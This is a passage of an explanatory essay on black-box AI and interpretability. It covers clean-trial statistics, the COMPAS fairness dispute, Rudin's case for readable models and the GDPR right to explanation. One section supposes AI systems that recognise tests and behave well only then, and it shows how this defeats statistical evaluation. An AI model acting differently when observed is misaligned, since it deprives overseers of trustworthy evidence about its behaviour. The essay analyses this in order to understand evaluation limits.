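In 2019 and 2020, several academics made the argument at greater length. Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, offered a fairly modest version in *In Defense of the Black Box* (2019). She argued that black boxes are useful in three cases: when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when they give the best results, and when they point scientists towards ideas worth investigating. Doshi-Velez and Kim could accept the first case, since they had already exempted machines that sort post from the need for interpretability. Caruana would dispute the second, because the pneumonia networks had also seemed to give the best results.

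Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that many medical treatments work for unknown reasons. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades without being sure why it helps. He also argued that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation can still be useless or harmful. If so, a doctor who prefers an explainable model to a more accurate one may be giving up real benefits for a false sense of security. London recommended carefully validating each system for a specific, clearly defined task.

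That last condition addresses much of the asthma problem. Nobody had validated the pneumonia networks for deciding whom to send home, so under London's rule nobody should have used them for that.

Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, criticized the concept itself in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as showing that a decision was justified or didn't discriminate. There may be other ways to do that. A lender worried about discrimination can compare how its model treats similar applicants from different groups, or check where the training data came from. Krishnan thought that people who talk about a "black box problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem, and so overlook the others. *Trust in AI* (2022) went further, claiming that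 interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interaction with the black box is both.

Krishnan's advice is useful because it forces people to say what they want an explanation for, but it works best when they are able to say. Doshi-Velez and Kim's case for interpretability was about goals that nobody can write down completely. It is hard to choose the best means to such a goal, or to check whether you have reached it.

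### What the argument assumes

Hinton's surgeon comes with a cure rate attached. In real life somebody has to find it out, and a good test record is enough to justify using a black box only if four things are true:

1. People can measure the outcome they care about.
2. The test cases resemble the cases that the system will meet in use.
3. Failures are rare enough, or easy enough to recover from, that people can afford to learn from them.
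4. The system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### Measuring the outcome

Results are sometimes easy to measure. A program either wins a game of Go or loses it, and a hospital can count how many cancer patients are alive after five years. Measuring them is harder for a lender, which learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans but not whether the people it refused would have.

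Whether a prediction is acceptable also depends on how it is used. Caruana notes that an insurer setting prices would want its model to predict fewer deaths among pneumonia patients with asthma, because they do die less often. The same prediction is just as accurate in a hospital, but it is dangerous if the hospital uses it to send patients home. Caruana therefore wanted to keep asthma in the data and use a model that people could read and edit for their own purpose.

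Even a clear-cut outcome can mislead people who measure it only once. At the 2017 conference, Joelle Pineau described an experiment with two methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. According to Abel's notes in KDnuggets, either method could do significantly better than the other on the same task, depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Researchers can solve this by running the experiment more times, without knowing what the programs learned.

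### Testing on the right cases

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) takes its name from a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. The paper describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag, which appeared on many of the horse pictures in its dataset. The classifier scored well because the tag was in the test pictures too. The researchers discovered this by mapping which pixels influenced its decisions, and they argue that such behaviour often goes unnoticed if nobody interprets the model.

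Testing can often find such flaws. Someone who suspected that the horse classifier relied on the tag could have tested it on photographs of horses without one. With the pneumonia networks, researchers could have changed the asthma entry in each patient's record from "no" to "yes" and watched the predicted risk fall. They could have done this for all 46 variables in an afternoon, so Caruana somewhat overstated how helpless people are with a network they can't read. But checking combinations of variables would take much longer, and nobody can change every possible detail of a photograph. Changing inputs one at a time to see what a model responds to is also very close to what LIME does, so it isn't obvious whether to call it testing or interpretation.

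A randomised trial avoids most of the problem because it tests the model on real patients in real use, but it can need a great many of them. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma and, as in the earlier invented example, 6% of asthmatics die in intensive care, 20% die at home and 11% of other patients die either way. If doctors make the decisions, 10.75% of all patients die. If the model sends every asthmatic home and changes nothing else, 11.45% die. Researchers would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

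If they suspected asthma from the start, they could compare the asthmatics alone. The difference between 6% and 20% is so large that fewer than 90 asthmatics in each group would be enough, which means recruiting about 1,750 patients per group instead of 32,000.

Understanding can be valuable even to people who trust trials. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the deep-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho agrees with LeCun that trials can establish that a drug works without anyone knowing the mechanism, and he thinks interpretability may not be necessary for deploying AI. But he calls it extremely useful, because people who know the mechanism can guess more accurately which patients a drug will help, which makes trials easier and surprises less likely. That knowledge matters because a trial in Pittsburgh may not predict a drug's effects in Nairobi.

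### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), so np = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and

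p ≈ 3/n

If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
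| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so a system that fails once in 3,000 trials might have a true failure rate as high as one in 630.

Whether 3,000 clean trials are enough depends on how many people will use the system and what happens when it fails. They are more than enough for a program that suggests films. A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day could pass the same test and still fail a million times a day. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to cover about 300 million miles without killing anyone to show that it is no worse. These examples support the symposium organisers' point about rare but serious mistakes.

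The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 3,000 questions by making small changes to 30 basic ones, and the system tends to get all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the tester has closer to 30 trials, for which the bound is 1 in 10.

People can accept weak bounds if they can catch and fix failures later. Aspirin, for example, had been on sale for about 80 years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. They established the link by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who had caught similar viral infections without developing it, and nobody needed to know the mechanism to put a warning on the packet. Outcome data eventually exposed the problem, but only after children had died, and people could correct it only because the harm was limited enough that everyone else survived.

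Hinton later came to worry about failures that nobody could correct. In 2023 he said he had suddenly changed his mind about whether AI would become more intelligent than people, and Fortune (2023) quotes him asking, "How do we survive that?" He had changed his mind about how dangerous AI is, and he didn't take back what he had said about explanations. But his surgeon is a poor model for the systems he now worries about, because a hospital can stop using a bad surgeon after the first few deaths.

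### Systems that know they are being tested

A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's home. Everyone in the 2017 debate could similarly assume that the models they had in mind would not behave differently because they were being tested, since a network whose input is 46 entries from a medical record receives no information about why someone is running it.

The assumption had already failed for some machines. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory tests would not have revealed this. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software didn't detect a test.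 Their success is encouraging for people who rely on behavioural testing, but the method worked because the researchers could make their test look like normal driving.

Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, as later experiments measured. To see what this does to the rule of three, suppose that a system recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those, and otherwise fails at its normal rate p. Its failure rate under testing is then (1 − r)p, and that is the only rate that the tests can bound. After n clean trials,

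p < 3 / (n(1 − r))

If the system recognises none of the tests (r = 0), 3,000 clean trials put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound weakens to 1 in 100. If it recognises 99.9%, the bound is 1, which excludes no failure rate. Running more tests helps only if the system fails to recognise some of them, and the tester usually doesn't know r. If r might be 1, any number of clean trials is compatible with any failure rate.

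## 2016–2020: fairness and the scoring of defendants

A score worked out from a questionnaire can't recognise a test, so the scoring of criminal defendants is a fairer trial of the view that results are enough. The best-known tool in American courts is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by a company called Northpointe. It had assessed more than a million people since 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

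COMPAS uses 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and officials fill in the rest from criminal records. The software gives scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including the risk that the person will commit another crime of any kind. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to *Machine Bias*, by the news organisation ProPublica, Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes education and employment but did not reveal the exact calculation. COMPAS is a black box because its exact calculation is secret. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that people could probably read the formula if Northpointe published it.

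### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years' confinement followed by five years' supervision.

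Loomis appealed, arguing that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information and that he couldn't check the score's accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighed his answers. The state's supreme court ruled against him in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that the score was wrong. This only partly answers his objection, because if the true number had been 2, he could have pointed out the error but couldn't have shown how much it affected his score.

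The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for a sentence. Any report containing a score must carry a warning to judges that Northpointe keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

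Loomis also objected that the score took his sex into account. He thought COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said it scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Neither side could prove its account, though anyone with the formula could have quickly checked. The court allowed the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate, without settling how COMPAS used it. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief.

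### ProPublica and Northpointe

Two months before the ruling, ProPublica had published an analysis of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these figures:

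| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, scored higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, scored higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk (805 of 1,795), compared with 23% of the white defendants who were not rearrested. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. COMPAS had given low scores to 48% of those who were rearrested, compared with 28% for black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

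Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score predicted rearrest about equally well for both groups. Police rearrested 63% of the black defendants with such scores and 59% of the white ones. A judge who sees a score of 7 wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and by that standard COMPAS wasn't biased against black defendants. ProPublica answered that the software looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly labelled a future criminal.

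*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly kept too many repeat offenders in their sample, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The paper also found that the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it doesn't clear COMPAS of the charge of bias, which was based on those rates.

### Why a score can't satisfy both sides

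The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that usually can't go together. Her argument rests on an equation that holds for any method of sorting people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across races.
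- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but are rated high risk anyway.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and 300 of them are rated high risk. Those 300 must be 60% of everyone rated high risk, so another 200 people are rated high risk but don't reoffend. They are 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%.

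In the other group the base rate is 30%. The score correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of about 17%. In both groups, 60% of the people with high scores reoffend, and the score misses 40% of reoffenders. Yet people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a high score in one group as in the other.

In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 38%, far above the 23% for white defendants. The actual rate was 45%, largely because COMPAS rated a smaller share of rearrested defendants as low risk among black defendants than among white ones. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the black false positive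 rate to the white rate while keeping the predictive values equal would mean rating about 70% of black reoffenders as low risk.

The different kinds of equality are compatible only if the groups have equal base rates or the score never raises a false alarm, and no real risk score is that accurate. If neither condition holds, somebody has to decide which kind of equality to give up. Courts could use different cut-offs for different races, for example, but then a high score would no longer mean the same thing for everyone. The equation also applies to judges who sort defendants by instinct.

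ProPublica found the unequal error rates in COMPAS from scores and arrest records, Northpointe defended itself with the same kind of evidence, and Chouldechova needed only algebra to explain the conflict. None of this required seeing inside COMPAS, and publishing its formula would not have removed the conflict. This weakens the claim that people have to look inside a model to check it for discrimination, and supports Krishnan's advice to look for other ways to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim had used fairness as an example of something that nobody can fully write down, but in this case people wrote down at least two reasonable definitions, and the problem was that they conflicted.

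Some problems can't be found by examining either a tool's outputs or its formula. Chouldechova points out that the data record arrests, not crimes, and that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, the base rates are wrong, and so are the disputed error rates.

### What the outputs left open

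The table shows that COMPAS made different mistakes about black and white defendants, but not what in the formula led to the difference. ProPublica looked for the cause with a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several variables. It reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants who were similar in age, sex, criminal record and whether they later reoffended.

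Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, disagreed. Northpointe's documentation implied that a person's raw score falls by a fixed amount with each year of age, in which case the lowest scores at each age would form a straight line when plotted. They found a bent line instead, with the lowest scores falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so an analysis that assumes a straight line can mistake an effect of age for an effect of race.

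When the researchers subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the scores, knowing a person's race hardly helped them predict the remainder. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race beyond its links with age and criminal history. But they had none of the answers about jobs, education or drug use, and they couldn't verify their reconstruction. Two teams had used much the same data to reach opposite conclusions about what drove the scores, a disagreement that the formula and the full set of answers would probably have settled.

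What drives a score matters even if its error rates are acceptable. One COMPAS question asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job that pays more than the minimum wage, which is close to asking whether they are poor. Two formulas could be equally accurate, one relying mainly on past crimes and the other on poverty, and many people would object to keeping someone in jail on the basis of poverty. Race can enter a score in the same indirect way. A formula's outputs can show that poor or black defendants get higher scores, but it is much harder to tell from the outputs alone which questions are responsible.

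People also need to find mistakes in their own records. If each of the 137 answers independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3%. Rudin and colleagues found people in Florida with long criminal histories and the lowest possible score, but couldn't tell whether the scores were mistakes. Errors can affect simpler models too. They also describe a Californian who killed someone after being released, and whose score from a much simpler system was too low because of a typing error.

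Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, discovered a mistake in his COMPAS form only after he had been refused parole. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. This is a strong case for giving people more information, though not necessarily the formula. If Northpointe had rerun the software with the corrected answer, he would have learned whether the mistake changed his score. He would have needed the formula to argue that it gave some answer too much weight.

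Judges have a similar problem when they combine a score with other information. COMPAS ignores the defendant's current charge, so a man accused of kidnapping who had no earlier record received the lowest score, 1. A judge who doesn't know that COMPAS ignores the charge might treat the score as evidence that the kidnapping charge isn't a sign of danger.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Many researchers hoped to solve such problems by keeping black-box models and explaining their outputs. Rudin argued that this was a mistake for high-stakes decisions, and that people should use inherently interpretable models instead.

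Her main argument is that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation always matched the model, we could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the rest, and a defendant can't tell whether their case is among them.

An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may still describe a different calculation from the one the model performs. Rudin's example is ProPublica's regression, which approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race. COMPAS may have produced much the same scores from age and criminal history. If so, telling a defendant that the software rated them high risk because they are black could give the wrong reason, even if it summarized the pattern in the scores well.

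This argument is stronger in a courtroom than in a laboratory. A developer can use a rough explanation as a clue and check it, as LIME's users could after it highlighted the snow behind the huskies. A misleading clue might waste the developer's afternoon, but a defendant who gets a misleading explanation may spend months contesting the wrong thing. Later experiments tested how easily explanations can hide a model's bias.

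Rudin's alternative to COMPAS was a rule list that a computer learned from the Broward County data:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On that county's data, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Readers can also see exactly how the rules use sex, which the lawyers in Loomis's case couldn't establish for COMPAS. The list flags every 18-year-old man regardless of his record, and people who object to that can argue about the rule itself.

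Being readable doesn't make the list fair by ProPublica's standard, because Chouldechova's equation applies to it too. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by that standard.

Rudin argued that black boxes are popular partly because no company can charge much for a four-line model that anyone can copy. She suggested that governments forbid black boxes in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

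### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

That proposal would have little effect if readable models were usually less accurate. Rudin called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, particularly for data in tables whose columns have clear meanings, such as age or number of arrests.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a simple formula using only age and number of past convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 inputs. They also paid 400 people online to each guess which of 50 defendants would reoffend, based on short descriptions giving sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. These amateurs were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS.

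The human result turned out to depend on the set-up. Dressel and Farid told participants after every guess whether they were right, and nearly half the defendants in their data reoffended. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got similar results under those conditions, but algorithms did better than people on three other sets of data. For violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. (Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have scored 89%.)

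This is evidence for using algorithms, but not for using black boxes. Lin and colleagues trained their own logistic regression, which people can read, and it was as accurate as COMPAS on violent crime and slightly more accurate on crime in general (68% against 65%). It ranked people by risk more accurately with 15 pieces of information about each person than with five, so a very short model can lose some accuracy, but 15 weights are still few enough to read. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, likewise found that logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as more complex methods such as random forests.

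Rudin reports that interpretable models also did as well as black boxes in lending, as Caruana's additive models had on pneumonia. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted who would default and then explain it. Her team instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won a prize.

She also gave a reason to expect such ties. When data are limited and noisy, many different models fit them almost equally well, and the larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. Reoffending fits this description, since every method described here gets about a third of cases wrong when predicting crime in general. But the same argument suggests that readable models should be harder to find for tasks where a complicated model can get nearly everything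 right, and recognising objects in photographs is much closer to that kind of task.

For images, Rudin proposed a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows in the training set, then add up the similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers built them from. Unlike a heat map made afterwards, the comparisons are part of the calculation. But a person can see only that the network rated two throats as similar, not how it measured similarity. Whether such a network can be readable without losing accuracy depends partly on how much of the calculation people want to read.

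The claim is weakest for language. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers reported training small language models with most weights fixed at zero, which gave each neuron only a few connections and made the computations easier to trace. Fixing more weights at zero made the models easier to understand but less capable. Making the models larger reduced this trade-off, though the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Rudin could reply that far more effort has gone into making language models capable than readable. But nobody has yet built a language model that people can read like a rule list and that performs like a leading chatbot, so anyone who wants to understand the leading models has to start with a black box.

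## 2016–2026: is there a legal right to an explanation?

Eric Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS had turned his answers into a score, but the Wisconsin courts decided that he did not have to be shown the formula. In April 2016, while his appeal was still undecided, the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Many people thought it gave Europeans a right to that kind of explanation. Lawyers argued over whether it did for almost nine years before the EU's highest court ruled on the question.

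### The disputed text

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article doesn't mention explanations.

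Articles 13 and 14 come closer. They require organisations that make such decisions to tell people so and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request.

The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, under which people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals form the preamble to an EU law. They give the reasons for the law, and courts use them to interpret it, but they aren't binding by themselves.

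### Does the right exist, and would it help?

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They relied mainly on the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information". They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out whether it was less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. They questioned whether a deep neural network could be explained this way. Companies had reason to worry, because fines could reach €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

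Goodman and Flaxman thought explanations would help people understand how discrimination arises, and simulated a case in which the cause isn't obvious. Every applicant, white or not, had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approved people only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for repayment was above 90%. It approved all the white applicants. But when non-white applicants made up less than 30% of the sample of 500, it refused them all, because it had too little data about them to be confident. People might miss this cause, even though anyone could spot the discrimination itself by comparing the two groups' approval rates.

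Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the binding text gave people only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. A lender can tell you in advance that it considers income and debt, but it can't explain a refusal until it has refused you. Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision, so they can only cover the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they argued from the case law on an earlier directive that it required nothing more. They added that an earlier draft of the GDPR had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, and that lawmakers seemed to have left it out on purpose.

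They also doubted that the right would be worth much even if it existed, because the rules covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank might escape them by having an employee approve each refusal. The EU had had a similar rule on automated decisions since 1995, but according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), it remained a dead letter.

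When a model is simple or linear, explaining how the system works can also explain its individual decisions, as Wachter and colleagues accepted. If a lender publishes a simple formula, for example, applicants it refused can put in their own income and debt and see exactly why. The distinction between explaining systems and explaining decisions matters most for models that nobody can work through by hand.

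Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, answered that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They argued that the information must be good enough for people to use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. This seems to be the better reading, because someone who knows only that the lender considers income and debt has almost nothing to contest.

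In *Slave to the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2017) thought explanation was probably the wrong remedy anyway. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments, certification and the duty to build privacy protections into a system from the start. A summary of their argument by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*, reports that they also favoured outside audits of a system's inputs and outputs. They warned that source code might not help people much, and that publishing it could expose private data or let people game the system.

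In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) added that privacy law had a history of placing unreasonable burdens on ordinary people. An individual right to an explanation helps only those who know about the right, use it, understand the explanation and have time to act on it. One person's explanation also can't show that a lender treats a whole group worse. Likewise, no defendant could have found the unequal error rates in COMPAS by asking about their own score.

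### What would have changed the decision?

Wachter and Mittelstadt also looked for a kind of explanation that companies could give regardless of what the law required. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written with the computer scientist Chris Russell, they argued that explaining a complex model's internal logic was technically hard and that the GDPR didn't require it. They proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result.

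Suppose a lender approves a loan if

0.4 × income − 0.3 × debt ≥ 10

with income and debt both in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 25 scores 16 − 7.5 = 8.5, which is 1.5 too low. Each extra thousand of income adds 0.4 to the score, so the applicant would need 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75 more. Each thousand less debt adds 0.3, so 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 less would also do. The lender can therefore tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €3,750 higher or their debt €5,000 lower.

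For other models, a computer searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one and y′ is the score it needs, which is 10 in this example. The function d measures how much the application has changed. If λ is small, the search prefers tiny changes even if they don't reach the required score, so the computer raises λ until the altered application gets close enough.

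The lender can do this without understanding the model, by running it on altered applications and seeing which are approved. Unlike LIME, which also alters inputs, a counterfactual specifies a change that would reverse the decision.

The nearest change depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each change by how much that variable typically differs between applicants. If incomes typically differ by 10 and debts by 20, the income change counts as 3.75 / 10 = 0.375 and the debt change as 5 / 20 = 0.25, so the lender would advise the applicant to reduce their debt. If debts typically differ by only 10, the debt change counts as 0.5, so the lender would advise earning more. Either change would get the loan approved, so it makes sense to tell applicants about more than one.

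A true counterfactual can also leave out the most important factor. If the lender subtracts 2 points from anyone who lives in a certain postcode, an applicant there with an income of 45 and a debt of 25 scores 18 − 7.5 − 2 = 8.5. The lender can truthfully tell them that €3,750 more income would have been enough. It doesn't have to mention that they would have scored 10.5 and got the loan if they had lived somewhere else.

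Some counterfactuals are useless as advice. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of telling a 55-year-old that the lender would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't get younger but could use the answer as evidence of age discrimination.

Even sensible advice can fail with a complicated model. Under the simple formula, an applicant who pays off more than €5,000 will also get the loan, but a neural network might approve them if they pay off €5,000 and refuse them if they pay off €6,000. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about how a model behaves unless its result also holds for a range of similar cases. It suggests that lenders state that range on a card. In its example, the advice holds as long as the applicant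 increases their savings by enough and doesn't open a checking account. The lender has to run many more tests on the model to write such a card, but still doesn't have to know how the model works.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice first dealt with the word "solely". A lender had turned someone down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by Górski. Otherwise, the agency would not have owed the applicant an explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender could not have given one because it didn't know how the agency calculated the score.

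The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the right itself in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused the applicant, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained the assessment properly. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

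CK tried to enforce that ruling, but the city of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told her nothing more. She went back to court, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought she should get the formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, she could have checked whether the company was telling the truth. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled her to all of it.

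The judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result in their own case. They used Recital 71 to interpret the binding article, and reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued and rejects the narrower reading Wachter and colleagues had defended.

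The judges required the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that the person can understand. Sending someone a complex formula would not satisfy this, and nor would a detailed description of every step. A company can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. In a case like CK's, the judges said, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The Court therefore disagreed with Wachter and Mittelstadt about whether the right exists, but accepted something very like the explanation they had proposed.

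The judges also ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much to pass on. They found an Austrian law that generally let companies refuse in such cases incompatible with the GDPR. Under this rule, Northpointe would have had to show its formula to a regulator or court, rather than simply declaring it secret as it did in Wisconsin.

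*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares several countries' laws, concludes that the right to an explanation now has content in the EU but does not exist in India. The ruling seems to go further than some earlier national decisions. Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required companies to disclose only the weight they gave each factor across all their cases. That could mislead an individual applicant, since a model might give income half the weight in general and still refuse a particular person because of their credit history.

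CK's case also supports Edwards and Veale's point about burdens. She had to go to court repeatedly over a €10 phone contract, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court agreed with her.

### Explaining or justifying

It is still unclear how closely an explanation has to match the model. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an account that fits the decision but describes a different calculation, which was Rudin's complaint about post-hoc explanations. The judges didn't say how anyone should check an explanation and didn't adopt the expert's proposal, so applicants will often have to trust the company or persuade a regulator to investigate.

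Górski thinks a technical explanation is the wrong thing to ask for. He argues that applicants can't do much with weights or heat maps, which researchers designed for developers, and he cites studies in which lawyers didn't know what to make of them. Like Zerilli and his colleagues, he compares algorithms with judges, and he wants lenders to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, as a judge does.

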